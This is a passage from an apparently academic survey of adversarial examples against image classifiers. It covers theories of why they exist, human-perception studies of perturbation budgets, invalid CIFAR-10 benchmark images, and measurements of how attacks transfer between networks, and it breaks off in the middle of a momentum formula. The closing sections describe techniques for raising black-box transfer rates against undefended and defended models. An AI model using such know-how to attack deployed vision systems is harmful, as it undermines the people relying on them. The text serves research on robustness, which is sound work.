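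Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes fill by enclosing the images of each class in a box aligned with their main directions of variation. The volume of the box was e^(−λn), with an average λ of 0.80 for 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds and 2.91 at 96 × 96. For typical perturbations, the theorem gives a guarantee only if λ is below roughly 0.0003. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to generate most of the images by flipping, cropping and filtering a smaller set, but this is unlikely to explain why they exceed the threshold by a factor of more than 2,000.

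The theorem also raises a logical difficulty, because it applies to every way of dividing the cube among the classes, including the correct one. If natural images met its assumptions, tiny changes would turn most pictures of pandas into pictures of something else, rather than only changing how a network classifies them. People do not seem to see this happen. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) identifies the gap in the argument, which is that most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images might lie near the centre.

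Gilmer and colleagues checked their bound on MNIST by constructing an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors to lie about five times as far away at a similar error rate, so concentration does not explain why the trained network's errors are so close.

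*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier even for the spheres task, using a modest amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the concentration results as a warning about geometry. A robust image classifier may exist but be hard to find with the available algorithms.

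Whether the number of dimensions matters seems to depend on what the extra pixels contain. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank detailed photographs to several sizes and trained 192 networks on them. Against the most robust network at each size, an attack that succeeded on 90% of the food photographs needed a typical change of 4.5 brightness levels per value at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 1.9 at 400 × 400. The concentration theorems cannot explain this, because their assumptions fail on these images. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible.

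### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin start from the fact that photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Training determines how a network labels that part, but the decision boundary extends into the rest of the space, where the data barely constrain it.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One class lies at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), so x₂ is always zero. The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the classes and is at distance 1 from both. A tilted boundary, 0.1x₁ + 0.995x₂ = 0, still classifies both correctly but is only 0.1 away from them. The attacker reaches it mainly by changing x₂, which never varied in the training data.

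Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, but tilting the boundary can still leave almost all labels unchanged. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect when the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

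They attributed the tilt to overfitting, in which a model adapts to chance patterns in its training data. To test this on 3s and 7s, they trained linear support vector machines with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. They measured the tilt from the boundary midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The tilt was about 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation and reached 92% with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised models fitted the training digits almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and their adversarial perturbations looked like faint noise, as those for deep networks do.

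If the same holds for deep networks, suitable regularisation should remove the strongest adversarial examples without reducing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin admitted they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that several common methods gave no significant protection, and that even an ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, because perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks keep the image closer to the natural data.

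Tilting cannot be the whole explanation, because some adversarial examples lie within the region of the data. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere, in a task with no low-variance direction along it. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that also found adversarial examples on the data manifold.

### Too little data or too few parameters

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a shape that can separate the two spheres perfectly. With 50 million training points, the network separated them perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With one million, it still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the ellipsoid was too long or too short along most of its 500 axes. These faults cancel out on a random point, but an attacker can expose them by moving the point along a particular axis.

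In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound on the data needed for robustness in a simple model where each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as √d. In the same model, a single example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy. Images of 224 × 224 pixels have 49 times as many dimensions as images of 32 × 32, so by this rule they would need about seven times as much data for robustness.

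Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a related bound in 2021. A model can fit N training examples with noisy labels using about N parameters, but it needs roughly N × d parameters, where d is the number of input dimensions, to fit them smoothly, so that its output changes only slowly as the input changes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million parameters. The proof assumes that the data show concentration of measure, which may not hold for natural images, and the number would be smaller if the images vary in fewer than d dimensions.

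Meeting these bounds is necessary for robustness but does not guarantee it. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was trained on 300 million synthetic images and still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. More data clearly helps, but nobody has shown that a lack of data is the main cause of this vulnerability.

### Perceptual manifolds

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the dimension that matters is that of a class's "perceptual manifold", the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to the class, rather than that of the input space or the data. For the class "cat", this set contains every possible image to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9, whether or not a person would see a cat in it.

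To sample the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", as in PGD but with no limit on the total change, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

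(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. The two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions this quotient exceeds 2 with probability 2^(−d), which is a quarter for a surface and about one in a million for d = 20. The estimate is too low unless the sample is enormous, so the 2NN values for networks are lower bounds.

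| Set of images | Numbers per image | Participation ratio | 2NN estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, one text description | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

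CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Its manifold for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in almost every direction must pass close to every image, so any photograph of a dog has a confident "cat" nearby. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

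(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 per dimension in expected squared distance. The first term counts the D − d dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent and cannot come any closer to the point. The second term is the distance that remains within the other d dimensions. With D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

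The toy model shows a trend, but it does not produce small perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 perturbation that the L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds that were lower in dimension and lay farther from the noise images. In the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios of around 100, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same correlations.

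### What the measured dimension shows

Strictly speaking, the manifold has the same dimension for every network. If an image receives a "cat" probability above 0.9, so do all images close enough to it, because the network's output changes continuously. The manifold is therefore 3,072-dimensional at every point, and the participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread.

For an undefended network, most of that spread comes from the starting noise. The procedure stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, which takes only a small change, so the finished sample is almost identical to the noise image it began as. One million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, close to the measured value of about 3,060.

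The result still shows that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. Goodfellow and colleagues found something similar in 2014, when a single gradient step made a network classify random noise as a chosen CIFAR-10 class 75.3% of the time on average. But the participation ratio of 3,060 was measured on samples that began as noise, while the ratio of 10 was measured on photographs. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure starting from natural images, but they reported only the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise. For an undefended network, the participation ratio of these samples would probably be close to that of photographs, since the procedure would barely change the images.

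The procedure started from the same noise for every network, so the noise cannot explain the differences between networks. In robust networks, the procedure has to change the image much more, which erases more of the noise and leaves the samples more alike. The lower dimension is therefore a real property of these networks. However, the dimension and the distance come from the same procedure, so they are not independent tests of the theory.

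The correlation with robust accuracy does not establish a cause either. Adversarial training moves decision boundaries away from the training images, which could both raise robust accuracy and make a class harder to reach from noise. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a lower dimension, so the study has no case in which something other than adversarial training changed the dimension. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for the frog class, almost as high as an undefended network's. A better test would lower the dimension without adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy.

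### Why existence does not explain transfer

Even if every photograph lies close to an error of each of two networks, the same perturbation may not fool both. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value, so perturbations with unrelated causes would be nearly perpendicular. The concentration theorems limit the distance to the nearest error for each classifier separately but do not determine its direction, and neither does the dimension of a perceptual manifold. Overfitting is even harder to reconcile with the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on different images.

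Only the linear explanation included a prediction about transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, whose weights stay similar across training sets. They computed adversarial examples on a neural network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When both the source and target models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the source 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. The higher figure for the linear classifier fits the prediction, although they noted that their hypothesis did not account for all the shared errors. The hypothesis also does not explain what the networks have in common. Candidates include non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse,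 and superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

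## Tests of the norm bound on human observers

Attack scores, certificates and theorems about adversarial examples all rely on a norm to decide which perturbations are small. The norm stands in for a claim about people, but researchers have had different claims in mind:

- People cannot see the change.
- People may see the change, but they still give the image the same label.
- The correct label is unchanged, even if some people get it wrong.

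A photograph of a panda covered in faint grain looks altered but is still obviously a panda. Someone who glimpses it for a fraction of a second may mistake it for another animal, although its correct label is the same. An experiment can test whether people notice the perturbation, whether they still recognize the image at a glance, or whether its correct label is unchanged, but a result on one of these does not settle the others. Only the unchanged label is part of the definition of an adversarial example.

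Researchers have seldom tested any of the three before choosing a norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used norms on pixel values in their attacks. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

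Goodfellow and colleagues chose L∞ in 2014 because digital cameras round brightness values and so cannot register changes below a certain size. Tanay and Griffin called this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because people also respond to the number of pixels that change. Rounding also cannot justify the usual budget of eight brightness levels, because an image file loses only changes smaller than half a level.

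### Large norms that people overlook

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small norm between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. In their view, some images that look alike are far apart in norm, and some that are close in norm look different.

People see the same object in an image after a slight shift or rotation, even though the norm of the change can be large, so a small norm is not necessary for perceptual similarity. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 × 32 photographs that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted and rotated, causing a network to misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, at least one of them by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance from the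 original was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5. A norm compares each position only with the same position in the other image, so moving an outline by one pixel adds to the distance both where the outline was and where it is now.

A search within the norm bound never tries such images, and a model trained against that search may have no protection from them.

### How visible the usual budgets are

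Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested how visible adversarial perturbations are by showing crowdworkers pairs of images, either a photograph and its adversarial version or two identical images. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and participants then said whether the two were the same or different. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a baseline error rate. They called 7% of pairs with L∞ perturbations different at a budget of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

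People detect more perturbations when they know what to look for. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people examples of perturbed and unperturbed pictures, then gave them 50 bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each was perturbed. Participants nearly always missed perturbations of 1/255, but they identified a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

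Two other recent studies used smaller groups. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared photographs of faces side by side and tried to pick the altered one. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people labelled 25 altered and 25 unaltered images one by one, in random order.

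| Study | What the percentage measures | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Altered pairs called "different" | 11% | 39% | – |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Altered images called perturbed | over 50% | over 80% | – |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Altered face correctly picked | chance level | 60.8% | – |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* | Altered images called perturbed | – | 27.4% | 42% |

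The percentages are not directly comparable. Someone guessing at random between two answers flags half of the altered images, so a detection rate of 27.4% or 42% means little without the false-alarm rate. The blank screen in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues also hides the flicker that would otherwise reveal a change. Still, no study supports the claim that a perturbation of 8/255 is reliably invisible, and at 1/255 or 2/255 hardly anyone notices.

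An attacker needs no more than that against a network without adversarial training. Redgrave and Czajka found that perturbations of 1/255 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.72% to 0.15%. Invisible adversarial examples therefore exist. The doubts about visibility mainly concern tests of defended models, which use larger budgets because smaller ones cause fewer errors.

Attacks with the same budget can also differ widely in how visible their perturbations are. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks*, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255 (a common one in studies of transfer). They had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two. Since all 40 images were altered and people had to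 choose exactly half, these figures show only how visible the attacks were relative to one another.

*IAP* (2025) presents a method for placing an adversarial patch, a change confined to a small region of an image, where people are least likely to notice it. Twenty-eight participants, all with a background in machine learning, identified 4.2% of these patches, compared with 94.5% of the patches from an ordinary attack.

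Some attacks have no norm bound, so people have to judge directly whether the changes are visible. The testing framework *SCOOTER* (2025) collected over 30,000 ratings of images from such attacks. Its first results suggest that the attacks that fool models most often are not the hardest for people to see.

### Why no pixel norm matches what people notice

Perhaps L0, L2 and L∞ are simply the wrong norms. They belong to a family with one member for each positive number p, plus L0 and L∞ at the two ends:

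‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Larger values of *p* give more weight to the largest changes. Sen and colleagues found a way to test every ℓp norm at once. If a perturbation changes *s* of an image's pixel values by exactly *a* brightness levels each, its norm is *a* · *s*^(1/*p*). Two perturbations with the same *a* and *s* therefore have the same norm for every *p*. If people notice one sooner than the other, no ℓp norm can predict that difference.

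The participants saw a 299 × 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. They could also go back to the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks, in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at a known step.

Norms ignore where a change is and which colours it affects, but the size at which people noticed a change varied with both. In the photograph of the cat, the median participant noticed changes to 288 randomly scattered red values at 62 brightness levels, and changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. In the photograph of the panda, the median was 57.5 levels for 288 scattered red values, and 31 for the red, green and blue values of 96 pixels (288 values in all).

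The study also shows how far the common norms are off:

- For L∞, people noticed a change to a small rectangle in the middle of the cat picture at 35 levels, but a change to a much larger square at 12. L∞ ignores the number of pixels that change.
- For L2, people noticed a PGD perturbation of the macaw at a median length of 4.1, on the scale from 0 to 1. When every value in the picture changed by the same amount, they noticed it only at 17.3.

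The smallest PGD perturbation that people could see had a root mean square of only about two brightness levels per value. This is lower than other studies would suggest, probably because participants could switch back and forth between the altered picture and the original, which a real inspector often does not have.

No norm in the family fitted the data, though p = 3 came closest. Sen and colleagues also tried two other measures, but neither fitted. These were SSIM, a common measure of image quality that compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness one would have to shift to turn one image into the other. The experiment used only three photographs, so it is better evidence against the norms than for p = 3.

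### Distances computed by neural networks

A neural network can supply a distance that depends on what is in the picture. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. To compute it, one runs both images through an image classifier and records the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, the list of outputs is rescaled to length 1, so that only its direction matters. After an adjustment for the size of each layer, the outputs form one long list φ(x) for each image, and the distance is the Euclidean length of the difference:

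d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, including L2 and L∞ attacks, spatial distortions and colour changes, each at three strengths. With AlexNet as the classifier, the average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called "different". Even LPIPS distance computed from a network with random parameters matched people's judgments better than L2 distance did.

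Sen and colleagues, however, had found that distances inside a network matched people's perception less well than pixel norms did. They measured distance only in the network's last hidden layer, and they computed the adversarial perturbations on the same network, so the perturbations were designed to change its internal values. When people just noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. LPIPS, by contrast, also uses earlier layers, and AlexNet was not the network under attack.

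An attack can exploit the gap between LPIPS and human vision, as it can with a norm. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote two attacks that search within an LPIPS limit rather than a norm bound. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the image pairs from one attack "different" and 27% of those from the other.

LPIPS still has a clear advantage as a basis for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five test attacks, none of which used LPIPS. Accuracy was 0.5% for a network trained against L∞ attacks, 12.3% for one trained against L2 attacks, and 32.5% for one trained against attacks within an LPIPS limit. The L∞-trained network reached 55.7% under the L∞ attack alone, but only 4.6% under spatial distortions that people noticed only slightly more often. The stronger of the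 two LPIPS attacks reduced even the LPIPS-trained network's accuracy to 2.4%.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) search for adversarial examples using people's judgements of similarity instead of a formula. They found that the search needs only a few rounds, but a person has to take part in each one.

### Changes of label within the budget

A visible perturbation is still a fair test of a classifier if the correct label stays the same. Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still labelled perturbed images correctly. Each of their 399 participants labelled 25 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. One group saw the original images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well as networks, within norm limits from earlier work. Changing about 4% of the pixels in a digit reduced people's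 accuracy to 3%.

They cautioned that this does not mean that the adversarial examples in earlier papers are visible or invalid. An ordinary attack tries to fool a network and may never find the perturbations that also fool people, even though the norm bound permits them.

L0 may be an especially poor choice for digits, since changing a few well-placed pixels can close a gap or erase a stroke. In a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow compared digits from different classes and found that a different digit can be closer than a noisy copy of the same one under L0, L1 (the sum of all the changes) and L2. L∞ avoids this because two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is almost black in one and almost white in the other, so the distance between them is close to 1.

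A perturbation can change a digit's correct label without turning it into a clean example of another digit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what they call invariance adversarial examples, in which a perturbation within the norm bound changes the correct label but not the model's answer.

For a given digit, say an 8, the automated attack searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then alters the 8 to resemble that image as closely as the norm bound permits. For L0, it also groups the changed pixels into clusters and tries leaving some clusters out. One of the researchers altered more digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the norm bound.

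Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Perturbation | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A bound of 0.4 per pixel is so permissive because it lets a black pixel rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one fall from 1 to 0.6, which can reduce the digit to a fifth of its original contrast. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

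One defended network had a certified accuracy of at least 87% on the test digits for perturbations of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, and the network gave 96% of the automated examples their original label. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The network was robust on these digits by the usual definition, but often wrong by the error-region definition.

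Robust training made this kind of error more common. Among the automated examples at 0.3 that people relabelled, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did. Networks trained with larger budgets were more vulnerable to these examples, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended networks.

Tramèr and colleagues explain the trade-off through the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different correct label. If the training budget is smaller than this distance, larger changes that leave the correct label the same may still fool the model. A budget larger than the distance trains the model to ignore a change that alters the correct label. The distance differs from image to image, so a single budget can be too small for some images and too large for others.

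Networks can learn to be too robust because the training data are less varied than the images people can label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and a perturbation of 0.4 does not change it, but people do not recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

A better distance cannot solve this in general. If a distance always put images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels, one could classify any new image perfectly by finding the closest labelled example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as classification itself. This argument applies only to labels. A good measure of visibility could still exist, because measuring visibility does not require recognising what is in the picture.

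### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 used for MNIST are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results do not show that CIFAR-10, the main benchmark, has the same flaw. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for the flaw in CIFAR-10 after trying to work out why the benchmark remains unsolved.

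They began with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the size of the model and its training data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted the adversarial loss to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As both grow without limit, the first two terms approach zero and E remains. Further terms account for the quality of the synthetic images. For perfect images, the fit gave α = 0.24, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. At this value of α, a network has to be about 18 times as large to halve the first term.

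A network with 79 million parameters, sized according to the scaling laws, beat the previous best method's 267-million-parameter network by about one percentage point with the same training compute. A larger one still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ perturbations.

But the laws also predict a ceiling of about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated this from the limiting loss, E = 0.48, using a straight line fitted to their training runs to convert loss to accuracy. They estimated that reaching the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. The ceiling is an extrapolation and depends on the formula. A second formula, which fitted the low-quality data better, gave E = 0.52, which converts to about 87%.

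To investigate the ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack, and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

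About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a bird where the original photograph showed a cat. The others were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly on average. If they labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, their estimated accuracy rises to 96.46%, and the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

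The agreement between the two ceilings is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. It comes from three people who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study. They also mislabelled some of the original photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide, and this accounts for perhaps a third of their errors on the altered versions. The 90.46% figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network rather than the people. An attack that could compute gradients for the people would probably have produced more damaging images.

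The count of 727 also applies to only one network. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model it tests, so testing another model would produce different invalid images. The problem grows as defences improve, because an undefended network errs under perturbations much too small to change the object in the picture and so might yield far fewer invalid images.

### When people make the same mistakes

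If people and a network both see a bird in an altered photograph of a cat, the people may have been fooled, or the label "cat" may no longer be correct. Viewing time helps to distinguish these cases. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations computed on ordinary networks can mislead people, but only when they have limited time to look. The correct label has not changed in that case, because people recover it when they look for longer. Sharif and colleagues add that these perturbations were larger than the usual ones.

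Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs fool people more easily when computed on an adversarially trained, or robust, network, and extra viewing time may not help. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial images can influence people. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that people and robust networks may rely on some of the same coarse and fine detail in an image.

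These experiments show that adversarial perturbations are sometimes meaningful to people, but not that people are as vulnerable as undefended networks, which misclassify nearly every picture after changes of one or two brightness levels.

### The case for keeping the norm bound

A norm is practical because anyone can compute it exactly and get the same result, so researchers can compare defences without recruiting participants for each test. Proofs of robustness also need a precise set of permitted perturbations, which a norm bound provides. Nobody has a formula for the set of changes that people overlook.

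Supporters can also argue that resistance within a small norm bound is necessary for robustness, even if it is not sufficient. Laidlaw and colleagues, who want a broader test, describe the common L2 and L∞ limits as nearly contained in the set of imperceptible changes, so a classifier that fails within them cannot be robust to everything people overlook. Attackers of deployed systems often do not need an invisible change, which makes the norm bound too narrow to describe their attacks, but a failure within it is still a flaw in the model.

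Whether an error within the norm bound is the model's fault depends on the size of the bound. At 1/255, people nearly always miss the change and the correct label doesn't change, so an error is the model's fault. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, some of the errors counted against a strong model are answers that people would also give. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that training for robustness within any norm bound may be a futile way to pursue general robustness, because even conservative bounds made their networks ignore meaningful changes.

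Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which keeps the norm but requires people to inspect the images. Redgrave and Czajka instead report accuracy at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On the bird photographs, a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training scored 27.79% at 1/255 and 4.59% at 8/255, so most of its errors did not require perturbations that people could easily see.

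## Measurements of how often attacks transfer

Keeping a model secret protects it less if adversarial examples made for other models often transfer to it. Researchers have measured how often they transfer for thousands of pairs of models.

### Transfer matrices

A transfer matrix is a table with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Each cell shows how well the target performed on adversarial examples computed on the source. The diagonal cells show white-box attacks, because the source and target are the same network, and the other cells show transfer.

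Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, published an early matrix of transfer results between large image networks. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly and used each network to compute untargeted adversarial examples from them. Each cell gives the percentage of these examples that the target network still classified correctly, so a low number means the attack transferred well.

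| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 11% |
| ResNet-101 | 19% | 0% | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 0% | 21% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 22% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| GoogLeNet | 39% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 0% |

GoogLeNet classified only 5% of the examples from VGG-16 correctly, so 95 of the 100 transferred. A matrix need not be symmetric, since 89 examples transferred from ResNet-152 to GoogLeNet but only 61 transferred the other way. Other papers put the source models in the columns or report success rates instead of accuracies, so readers have to check the layout and metric before interpreting a matrix.

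The three ResNets differ mainly in depth, yet ResNet-50 was fooled no more often by examples from the other two than by examples from VGG-16. With only 100 photographs, chance alone can change a rate by several percentage points.

The perturbations were also large, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness levels. An L∞ budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. When Liu and colleagues kept the root mean square below 2, the examples still fooled the source model but transferred poorly.

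Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, but other networks almost never gave the altered photographs the chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the second network gives any of the 999 wrong labels, so it only has to disrupt whatever that network uses to recognise, say, a panda. For a targeted attack to transfer, both networks must also recognise the added pattern as the same wrong animal. Liu and colleagues got many more targeted examples to transfer by attacking several networks at once, using the average of the networks' output probabilities.

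### A benchmark of more than a hundred attacks

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer. Most used a ResNet-50 as the source model, and all were tested on the same 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended systems. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another.

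The table gives success rates for some of the untargeted attacks, so a higher number here means more transfer. ViT is the original vision transformer, and Swin is a later one.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
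| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Running the attack for ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the source network but lowered it on all seven other undefended networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the perturbation fits the source network so closely that it fails on others. White-box success is therefore a poor predictor of transfer.

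The gap is wider for targeted attacks, even though each attack could run for up to 300 steps. An attack called SU made ResNet-50 output the chosen label for 100% of the images, but ViT did so for only 0.9%. Liu and colleagues' method of averaging probabilities never produced the chosen label on ViT. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targeted use generally beat untargeted methods adapted for it, but an adapted method called L2T had the highest rate on ViT, 41.5%.

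### How attackers raise the transfer rate

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks into six families. Most of the improvements are meant to keep the perturbation from depending on details specific to the source model.

Momentum does this by combining the gradients from successive steps. The plain attack follows whatever gradient it finds at the current image, and that gradient can change erratically from one step to the next. The momentum attack keeps a running total g:

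g_new = μ · g_old + ∇loss / ‖∇loss‖₁

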